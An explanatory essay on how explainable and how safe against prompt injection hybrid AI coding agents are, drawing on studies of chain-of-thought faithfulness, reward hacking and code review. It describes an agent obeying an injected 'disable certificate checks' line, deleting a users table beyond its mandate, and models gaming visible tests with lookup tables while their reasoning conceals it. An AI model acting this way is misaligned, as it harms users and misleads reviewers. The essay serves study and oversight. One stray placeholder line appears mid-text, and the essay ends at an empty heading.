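# Explainability and safe prompt handling in hybrid AI coding systems

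## What is a hybrid AI coding system, and which two problems did it leave open?

A hybrid AI coding system is a programming tool that takes requests in ordinary language, as a chatbot does, and carries them out itself. It plans a change, edits the project's files, runs commands and tests, and reports back. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Jules from Google all work this way. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. These systems are called "hybrid" because they combine two styles of AI-assisted programming that were originally separate, vibe coding and agentic coding.

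In vibe coding, a person describes the result they want, a model writes the code, and the person judges it by trying it out, with little reading of the code. According to *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026), Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, coined the term in 2025. At first, the person still did most of the manual work, such as pasting the code into the project, running it, and pasting error messages back to the model. In agentic coding, a coding agent does this work. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. The developer states a goal, and the agent splits it into steps, works through them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

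A literature review from May 2025 compared the two styles and described them as already merging. Chat tools could now run and debug code (the review's example is Replit's Ghostwriter), while Codex, Claude Code and Jules had begun to accept broadly phrased goals, give feedback as they worked and ask clarifying questions. The review calls systems that combine the two styles "hybrid".

The definitions have merged as well. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, build the coding agent into the meaning of vibe coding. They model the practice as a triple of human developer, software project and agent, and the human contributes two functions to it:

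- H_req: D → I, which turns requirements (D) into instructions (I);
- H_eval: O → {0,1} × F, which takes an output (O) and returns accept or reject, plus feedback (F).

The second function does not include the agent's reasons. The person looks at the output and accepts or rejects it. This seems to be roughly the way many people now program, and it already contains most of the explainability problem.

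These tools have spread fast. A pull request is a proposed change, with a written description, that someone reviews before it joins a software project. On GitHub, the dominant host for such projects, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures come from GitHub's annual *Octoverse* (2026), as reported by Tom's Hardware in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. @IT's Japanese article on the same data, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, gives a total of 110 million pull requests for September, excluding spam, GitHub staff and identifiable bots. About 87% of the agent-started requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Projects merged 90% of the agent-started requests within two weeks, compared with roughly 86% of the others.

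GitHub sells a coding agent, so an outside count is useful. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines in commits (saved changes). In February 2026, 22.20% of projects had such traces. The paper's high estimate, 28.66%, assumes that agents' commits go undetected equally often in projects with and without configuration files. For projects that began after August 2025, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same team, put the range at 71.83% to 76.15%, though a great many of those projects are themselves tools for AI agents. All of these numbers are partial, because counts based on pull requests and those based on commits detect almost entirely different sets of agents, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*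 (2026).

### One objective, followed through the loop

The 2025 review illustrates hybrid systems with a sample objective: "Build a secure login system with 2FA and audit logging." Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. An audit log records who signed in, when, and what they tried to do.

Robbes and colleagues describe a four-step loop that would carry this out. The model only produces text, and software called the harness performs the steps. First, the harness sends the model the sequence of interactions so far, which at the start is little more than the task. Second, it parses the reply for tool calls and for a sign that the task is complete. Third, it runs any tool calls, and may ask the user's permission before running sensitive ones. Fourth, if the task isn't complete, it adds the reply to the sequence, with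 results in place of the calls, and repeats the loop.

The harness begins by assembling the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step. For the login job, that includes the toolmaker's system instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's ten words. It also includes any instruction files in the project, which are text files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that explain how to build the project, which conventions to follow, and how to test. Sometimes an agent wrote these files. Among the projects where Robbes and colleagues could measure them, 12.4% had more than 1,000 lines of such material, and in the newer projects the share was 21.2%. The user's own sentence may be a tiny fraction of what the model reads.

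The model then makes a plan, which might divide the job into a table of users with hashed passwords, a login page, a second-factor step, a log writer and some tests. It has to fill in many details that the sentence leaves out, such as whether the codes arrive by text message or through an authenticator app, and what happens to a user who loses their phone. It also has to settle whether the log includes failed attempts and network addresses, and how long the company keeps them. The agent can ask about these details or pick the answers itself.

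The model cannot open a file directly, so it then calls a tool by writing a structured request, typically in a format like JSON, that names the tool and its arguments. The request might be to read the file that defines the existing web routes or to install a library for one-time codes. The harness detects the request and runs it, perhaps after the developer approves it. Some developers set the harness to accept every call.

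The result goes back into the context, and the model reads it on the next pass. This lets the agent discover that the project already has a module for user sessions and adapt to it, or learn from a failed test that the second-factor check never runs. Text written by other people, such as a comment in a downloaded library or a web page about 2FA, also enters this way and becomes part of the same input as the user's request. After many passes, the input often reaches tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

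When the model's reply indicates that the work is done, the harness presents the change. The developer typically gets a summary from the model and a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. Some agents also open the pull request themselves. Since agents tend to run in the background while the developer does something else, this presentation may be the first thing anyone looks at closely.

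### What the review left open, and where it disagrees with itself

The review is enthusiastic about hybrid systems, which it describes as combining conversational speed, precise execution and continuous refinement. It then names three remaining challenges in a single sentence: explainability, safe prompt handling and "seamless cross-platform integration". About a page later, it also lists attacks through prompts or on the model itself, the need for audit trails that people can interpret, and the loss of developers' expertise as more of the work is automated.

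Cross-platform integration is an ordinary engineering problem. The other items mostly belong under explainability and prompt handling. An interpretable audit trail is part of an explanation, and an attack through prompts is a failure of prompt handling. Loss of expertise affects both, because an explanation is only useful to someone who can follow it. The review compares the situation to aviation and clinical decision support, where people in passive roles become less vigilant.

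The lists are odd given a comparison table earlier in the same review. Under explainability, the table credits agentic coding with a "full execution trace", including rollback logs and inspection of the action graph, and vibe coding with no native traceability. It also rates agentic coding as less sensitive to prompts and "robust to ambiguity through planning". If the table is right, a hybrid system that adds an agent to a chat window should already have solved most of both problems.

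Other passages suggest the opposite. The review warns of "opaque execution logic" in agentic systems, and its roadmap treats built-in explanations as a feature the next generation must add. It also concedes that people may need to step in when requirements are ambiguous, and that a good prompt for an agent needs enough structure to support independent decisions. A charitable reading is that the table describes a well-designed agent while the warnings are about the agents people had, though nothing in the table states this.

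The paper is a literature review, and neither entry is based on an experiment. It cites two other surveys for its claim that explainability is "built into the execution graph". The entries may still be true, but they are hypotheses, and fairly easy ones to test. Researchers could test the first by collecting traces of real runs and checking whether people can use them to say correctly why an agent did something. They could test the second by removing details from clear requests and counting how often the agent asks, guesses well or does damage.

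There is reason to doubt the first entry even before any test. A trace is the stored sequence of prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The harness that stores it sits outside the model, so it can record that the model output a request to install a package, but not the computation that led to that request rather than another. The model's reasoning text is also output, so we need separate evidence to know whether it reflects what produced the action, even though it may look like a record of that computation.

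### Three questions under one word

Part of the confusion comes from the word "explainability", which covers three questions that people often treat as one: what the agent did, why it did it, and whether the result matches what the person asked for.

For the login system, knowing what the agent did means knowing which files it changed, which packages it installed, which commands it ran and whether it sent anything over the network. A complete trace and the diff can together show this, but somebody has to read them.

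It is harder to find out why the agent acted as it did. Suppose it writes the audit log to an unprotected text file although the project has a database. The cause might be a line in CLAUDE.md, an error from a failed database connection three passes earlier, or a pattern that was common in the training data. If the developer asks, the agent will give a fluent answer, but that answer may have very little to do with the actual cause. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually produced the output.

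Whether the result matches the request is a separate question, and the review contains a good example. Its sample code for checking login tokens, included to illustrate vibe coding, has the secret key "mysecret" written directly into the program. Anyone who guesses or reads that key could forge a login. A trace would record the line accurately, the agent could honestly explain that the key is a placeholder to replace later, and a test that logs in with a valid token would pass. The code still isn't what somebody who asked for a *secure* login system wanted, and a person has to know what the key is for to see that. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, described this difficulty in an interview with Bhatia, *‘We see more developers building and pushing way more projects’*, saying that the hard parts are choosing what to make and then telling whether the result is right.

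A developer can have a full answer to one of these questions and no useful information about the others. So when a vendor calls a tool explainable, it is worth asking which of them a developer can answer with it.

### What prompt handling means

The review does not define "safe prompt handling" where it lists the term. Prompt handling can be defined as deciding which text in the context counts as an instruction, what that instruction authorises, and who may see the text. It is safe to the extent that the system makes those decisions correctly, even when the wording is imprecise or an attacker wrote part of the context.

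All of this comes up early in the login job. While looking up a library for one-time codes, the agent reads a help page that contains the sentence "disable certificate checks before you continue". The user never typed that, so it's unclear whether the agent should treat it as an instruction or only as information about the page's advice. Later the agent finds that the existing table of users has the wrong columns, and the simplest fix is to delete the table and create a new one. The user asked for a login system, but that request probably doesn't authorise deleting every account. To test whether the codes go out, the agent also opens a configuration file that contains the password for the company's mail server. The password is now in the context, so in a typical setup it has gone to the model's provider. It could also end up in the description of a public pull request.

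In a conventional program, the programmer settles much of this in advance by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A coding agent is useful because it mixes them. The review's architecture table lists the "chaining of system, user, and tool prompts" among the features of agentic systems, and that entry doesn't mention risk. Once the harness chains these prompts, the model may treat a sentence from the help page as if the user had typed it. If the finished login system then skips certificate checks, a developer who wants to know why has to work out which of those texts the agent was following.

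## Can an agent's own account of its work be believed?

A developer who finds that the new login system skips certificate checks can consult three accounts of the agent's work. The harness logs the agent's tool calls as they happen. The model writes the other two accounts, a chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before it answers or acts) and a closing summary, which often becomes the pull request description. Either text can contain false statements because the model composes it.

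### The log of tool calls

The log is the best place to find out what the agent did. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) specifies what a session log should contain and calls for the harness to make it as complete as it can. In the login case, the log would show when the help page with advice about certificates entered the context, and the later edit that turned the checks off. Like any trace, it would not show that the page caused the edit.

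The log also provides little evidence about whether the result matches the request. It includes test results, but only for tests that someone wrote. *Agentic process evidence* makes the same distinction between what happened in a session and how the session turned out.

A log needs careful reading even to establish what happened. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, describes several difficulties. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as coming from the "user", so an investigator could mistake them for a person's. Scheduled jobs may write to separate session files. Tool calls that appear in the system's logs but not in the session transcript can suggest that somebody tampered with the transcript. An investigator can work through these difficulties by checking one file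 against another, but neither the chain of thought nor the summary can be checked so directly.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

An agent's chain of thought appears to explain why it acted as it did. Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed 36 software engineers for *Useful but Unwieldy* and concluded that the engineers found these messages indispensable for transparency, scrutiny and trust in the agent. This finding describes the engineers' views, but whether the text deserves their trust depends on how faithfully it reflects the agent's reasoning.

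Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons, but they can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
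4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases with an acknowledgement divided by the number of cases where the hint changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues ran this test for Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. When this training made models exploit hints more,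 they disclosed doing so in under 2% of cases.

Two models are weak evidence for a general claim, and Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six categories of hint in 41,832 runs, at a setting that largely removes random variation. Five of the categories add text to the question, and these changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. The sixth reorders the options and rarely had any effect. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the difference.

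Young also scored every case a second way, using a keyword search that counted any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement and a panel of three other models that judged whatever the search missed.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
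| Tags around the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second row shows how much the result depends on the definition. Nearly every chain named the professor or otherwise passed the looser test, but only about half passed the Sonnet judge's test, which required the reasoning to rely on the hint to reach its answer. Results for DeepSeek-R1 also differed between studies. It scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, which he attributes to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader criterion for acknowledgement. A model therefore has no single faithfulness rate. Whichever of these methods was used, every model sometimes changed its answer because of a hint and gave reasoning that left the hint out. For the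 best model, this happened in about one case in ten.

Young also compared models' reasoning text with their final answers. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of influenced cases and in their answers in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and exactly zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. That may be too strong, because the prompt told them to select exactly one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the influence.

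### A chain can drive the answer and still leave things out

The reasoning text a model writes can affect its answer. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested whether models use what they write. The models had to track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and write down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement in a model's written work with a wrong one and let the model continue.

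In Qwen3 models, the final answer followed the planted error 16–18% of the time at the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, and 97–100% at 14 billion. When models had to answer without writing the steps, every capable model performed at chance with four or more swaps. The larger models were using the written steps to compute their answers.

This doesn't contradict the hint studies, because depending on the written steps is different from disclosing every influence on them. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put both properties into one scheme. They treat a run as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, and want the information that decides the answer to travel from P through C to A. They set three conditions:

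- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who knows the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C. If someone changes the reasoning, the answer changes.

Xin's edits test necessity. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates completeness, because the prompt then contains information that would help predict the answer and is missing from the reasoning. In the login system, completeness would fail if the sentence on the help page shaped the code but the reasoning discussed only the library's interface. The developer could read a sensible chain of thought that the agent did use and never learn about the page.

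### Catching errors does not require faithfulness

A chain of thought can be useful even when nobody knows whether it is faithful, because a reader can check its claims. Suppose an agent writes "the users table is empty, so I can delete it". A reader who looks at the table and finds 40,000 accounts has caught a dangerous mistake, whether that sentence was the real cause of the deletion or a justification for something the model would have done anyway. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) applies this approach systematically to coding agents. It splits their reasoning into single claims about the task, checks each against the evidence, and examines whether the faulty ones help explain incorrect patches.

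This second property is called monitorability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define it relative to an observer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given kind of monitor, human or automatic, can detect it in the reasoning or the response more accurately than a simple baseline does, on cases the monitor hasn't seen before. Faithfulness, by contrast, concerns how the text relates to the computation inside the model.

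Li and colleagues present two cases where an account has one of the properties but lacks another. In one, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. The researchers removed from its internal activity a component that tracked whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components, which is some evidence that the stated reasoning step reflected part of the model's internal computation. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models couldn't grade the analyses reliably, although it had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

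In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted the model's claim that null characters inside a string would make a C program underestimate the string's length and overflow its buffer. The overflow can't occur, because the functions that copy the string stop at the same null character. Human reviewers rejected the analysis. Confidently written security analysis seems hard to grade without working through the mechanism.

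The results were reversed in the other case. A monitor correctly identified the answers that a planted hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success does not show whether the reasoning was faithful. The monitor may not have needed the reasoning at all, since a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Both cases are small, and stronger judges might well do better on the security one, but they are enough to show that a pass on one property can't be treated as a pass on the other.

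### From exam questions to code

A coding agent's work in a real project differs greatly from exam questions and box puzzles. The agent makes dozens of calls, reads many files, and has no answer key with four options. Programming also often requires many dependent steps, which is encouraging because Xin's results suggest that models rely on written steps when they can't do the work internally. That gives a reader a better chance of seeing the plan. However, Xin tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and a much larger model may be able to do more without writing it down.

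Developers commonly reward coding models for passing tests, which can produce reasoning that leaves out how the model arrived at its answer. Jia and colleagues studied this by giving Google's small Gemma 3 models, of 4 and 12 billion parameters, buggy programs with some visible tests and rewarding fixes that passed those tests. The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all of the visible tests, but its success rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. Many of its fixes were lookup tables that stored the expected output for each visible test. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never included the lookup-table strategy, even when the answer used it.

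The team then changed the training so that only the reasoning directly affected the model's parameters. The model continued to cheat, but its reasoning now showed the lookup table far more often. The larger Gemma model showed the same trends. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to real programming, and it bears directly on the claim that an agent's reasoning reveals its shortcuts. However, the researchers designed the setting to make cheating easy, and they used models much weaker than those in commercial agents. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to write code that its reasoning doesn't reflect, but not how often this has happened in Codex or Claude Code.

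I would not carry the percentages over either way. -> placeholder

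## Why do reviewers accept code they cannot explain?

A developer who doubts an agent's account of its work can read the diff instead. But reading takes time, and agents have multiplied the amount of code to read without adding people to read it. The reader also starts at a disadvantage because an agent wrote the code, and programmers usually build a mental model of a program, a sense of how its parts work and affect each other, while writing it.

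### Less time for each change

A hypothetical team has 20 hours a week for review and receives 40 pull requests, so each one gets 30 minutes on average. If agents double the number of requests to 80 and the hours stay fixed, each gets 15 minutes. If a typical request also grows from 35 changed lines to 61, the review time per line falls from about 51 seconds to about 15, even if the reviewers are as diligent as before.

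The two line counts are real medians from before and after a surge in AI use at a business-software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Total volume grew 3.1 times because the number of active developers also rose, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

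AI use doesn't explain the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.46 times. Reviewers had to deal with the full volume, whatever its cause, and review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
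| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reviews and clicked "approve" on the rest.

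The comparison of individual requests doesn't support the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. He and colleagues compared requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written requests were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging. This is only a correlation, since the labelled requests may have been harder to review in ways the adjustments missed. Still, it suggests that the volume of changes reduced how much review all of them got, whether or not they were AI-written.

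*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a similar picture across 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell less, from roughly 50% in early 2024 to about 40%.

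In open-source projects, many contributors also barely know the code they are changing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of pull requests made jointly by people and AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and that most joint requests closed without an explicit review. Projects approved joint requests from low-ownership contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Someone has to maintain this code later. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was introduced, while their own code output fell 19%.

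### Code can work without anyone understanding it

If reviewers at He and colleagues' company were missing a lot, we might expect more changes to fail after merging. The usual sign of failure is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author opened bug fixes in the same project no more often than new features. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems fair.

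The share of pull requests that are reverted doesn't show that quality held up in every respect, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a failure, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. If the audit log in the login system silently omits failed sign-ins, nobody will revert anything until an investigator needs those entries. The share also looks better as the number of pull requests grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times at the final level of AI use, but pull requests as a whole rose 1.8 times. Bug-fix requests rose 2.6 times, and the researchers had no data to separate repairs to old code from repairs to new AI-written code.

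A revert rate reflects the quality of the code far more than the reviewer's understanding of it. A reviewer who approves a correct change without understanding it will cause no revert, and agents' changes may be correct about as often as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

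That result may help explain why reviewers accept code they can't explain. If such code usually works, approving it will usually turn out fine, and each good outcome makes the next approval easier. One developer interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said, "if the code just works, then you just accept it". Other interviewees thought that deep knowledge of the code helped them fix production failures faster, but that benefit comes after the reviewer has made the effort to understand the code, and it often goes to someone else.

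### What people miss in code they did not write

Several experiments have measured how much understanding people lose when a model writes the code. The most direct is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), which gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java problems. Each participant solved one alone, solved one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then planted errors in the two finished solutions and in a prepared solution to the third problem, and asked the participant to find them. The errors were small changes such as a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus. Participants didn't know this test was coming.

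Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had written with the chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. According to the researchers' statistical model, finding one error took about 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 in chatbot-assisted code, and 87.2 in unseen code. Participants also raised more false alarms in unseen code, where about 13% of the places they marked were not planted errors, compared with 2–3% in the other two conditions.

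The third condition most resembles reviewing an agent's pull request. The reviewer has a description of the task and the finished code, but hasn't written prompts or watched early versions fail. Someone who delegates a whole job to an agent and looks only at the result may be in much the same position, even though their name is on the request.

Participants needed about 14.5 minutes to produce code with the chatbot and about 24.7 without it, so they saved far more time than the half minute they lost on average in the error hunt. But each problem required only one method (a short, named piece of a program), and the difference between chatbot code and self-written code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The test also partly measures memory, since participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original. The experiment can't show whether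 the time lost later grows with the size of the code, which is what matters for larger systems.

Coding agents seem to leave people knowing less about their code than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Oertel and colleagues report an experiment with 54 students in which one group built a website with an agent and the other with a chatbot. The agent group scored about 59% on recognising their own code, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. On questions about what parts of the code were for, the scores were 63% and 86%. These gaps are 1.87 and 0.83 standard deviations, both very large by the standards of such research. The students were novices, and a professional could presumably understand more by reading the code. In another classroom experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted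 as their own, compared with 81% for those who could only use Google.

The results for learning are more mixed and seem to depend on how people use the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly sooner. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to AI raised scores on a later test without it by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who used the model to understand something did better than people who had it produce the work, but participants chose how to use it, so differences in motivation may explain this. Oertel and colleagues also cite two smaller experiments, with 15 and 21 participants, in which AI assistance made no major difference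 to comprehension overall.

People often know when they don't understand code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of their own code and the chatbot's equally, 12 said they understood their own better, and 3 said they understood the chatbot's better. Higher ratings were associated with finding errors faster. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* also judged their own understanding fairly accurately. So reviewers who accept code they can't explain don't necessarily think they understand it. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

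### What developers report about trust and review

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they record what people say about their habits, and many are run by companies that sell tools for AI-written code. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work in the past year for its *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), collecting the responses in October 2025. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 96% of them didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. The article's headline says that nearly half don't check such code, but its text says that fewer than half review it before committing it, so the share who check it is probably about half.

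Qodo, which sells AI code review, commissioned a survey of 500 engineers and engineering leaders at large US companies in March 2026. It found that 89% of the organisations had had at least one production incident related to AI. We can infer little about relative risk from this without a matching figure for human-written code. LeadDev reports that in a survey of 309 people by Flux, another vendor, 35% of teams wrote code with AI but wouldn't ship it because they lacked confidence in it.

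JetBrains also has a commercial interest, since it sells programming tools with AI features, but its results are about willingness to delegate rather than alarm. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) says its 2026 survey covered more than 15,000 professional developers. ITmedia, citing JetBrains' figures, reports that 43% of developers would leave code review entirely to AI, up from 33% a year earlier. The share who would let AI write application logic rose from 18% to 50%.

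Surveys from publishers that don't mainly sell coding tools also show distrust alongside heavy use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in 2025 that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% the year before, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). In the same survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to. Our World in Data cautions that the sample isn't random, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, reports that 57% of organisations require a person to review all AI-generated code. It also found that 29% of respondents thought reviews took longer with AI, while 24% thought AI saved time.

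None of these surveys tested whether anyone understood the code. Even the 57% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a silent approval counts as a review. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment.

### Cognitive debt, and the case against worrying about it

Researchers call the accumulated shortfall in understanding "cognitive debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands about software and what they need to understand for their current or future work. The size of the gap therefore depends on the task. A developer may know enough to change the colour of the login button but far too little to change how long a session lasts.

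Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies the term "cognitive debt" to whole teams. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is code that is hard to change, and intent debt, which is the lack of any written record of a system's goals and reasons. In her example, a student team in an entrepreneurship course found by week eight that simple changes were breaking unrelated features. The students blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

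Experiments support the claim that individuals understand less of the code they delegate, at least in the short run and on small tasks. The claim that teams lose understanding over months, and that this eventually slows them down, rests mostly on stories like Storey's. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 practitioner sources, such as blog posts and company articles, and found many reports of harder debugging and scattered knowledge. They deliberately didn't estimate how common these problems are, and they note that many accounts were responses to a post by Storey. A 28-month study of one company by He and colleagues had no measure of what its developers understood. A study that followed a company for that long and also measured understanding would be very useful.

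One can also reasonably argue that none of this is new. Programmers have long used libraries whose code they never read and copied Stack Overflow answers without fully understanding them. Storey accepts this, citing case studies from 1988 in which no developer understood all of a large system. She says a team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise say that a gap in one person's knowledge isn't necessarily a problem if a teammate can fill it.

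The comparison with libraries is limited because a library's author understood it when writing it, and thousands of other projects may run the same code and report its faults. Login code that an agent wrote last week runs in only one company, and possibly no person has ever understood it.

A good defense of the agent is that developers can ask it to reread the code and explain it whenever they need to. They can check that explanation against the code, even if they can't check the agent's account of why it wrote the code that way. A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues found no loss of maintainability when new developers took over code written with AI help. Storey is wary of relying on generated explanations, because a team can collect plenty of them without anyone learning how the system works.

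Accepting code without being able to explain it seems right for a throwaway script or an internal report. Many of Oertel and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction, delegating more readily when a task was simple, non-critical or easy to verify. A login system is none of these, and at least one person in the company ought to know what it does when the second authentication factor fails.

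### An explanation for whom?

A team that wants its code explained still has to decide who the explanation is for, because the people who depend on the login system need to know different things about it.

The developer about to merge the change wants to know what it does and which decisions the agent made that nobody asked for. For example, the agent may have chosen authenticator apps over text messages, or given users who lose their phones no way to regain access.

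A maintainer who inherits the code a year later can see that it uses authenticator apps but needs to know why, and what alternatives the team rejected. Storey lists slow onboarding as a symptom of cognitive debt when the documentation describes what the code does but not why. The engineer on call during an outage needs to know something narrower, such as what else will stop working if the audit log is switched off. The software engineer and blogger Osmani writes that "on-call becomes expensive" if AI wrote the code and nobody can explain it.

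A security team thinks about attackers, so it wants to know where the secret keys are, how many times someone can enter a wrong login code, and whether certificate checks are on. For code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, Osmani recommends that a person work through the possible attacks and that a security tool scan the code before it merges. An auditor might never read the code, and instead asks who approved the change, whether that person had the authority, and whether the company followed its own rules.

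Most reviewers would not have time to read a document that answered all of these questions. Some of the needs also conflict. An auditor needs a record that has not changed since the approval, while a maintainer needs a document that is kept up to date. The developer may be content with an accurate summary from the agent, but a security team needs an account from someone who was trying to find fault with the code. In practice, the pull request description often has to serve all of these readers, and it may be only a few paragraphs that the agent wrote for the person merging the code.

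## What do tools that record and explain agents' decisions add?

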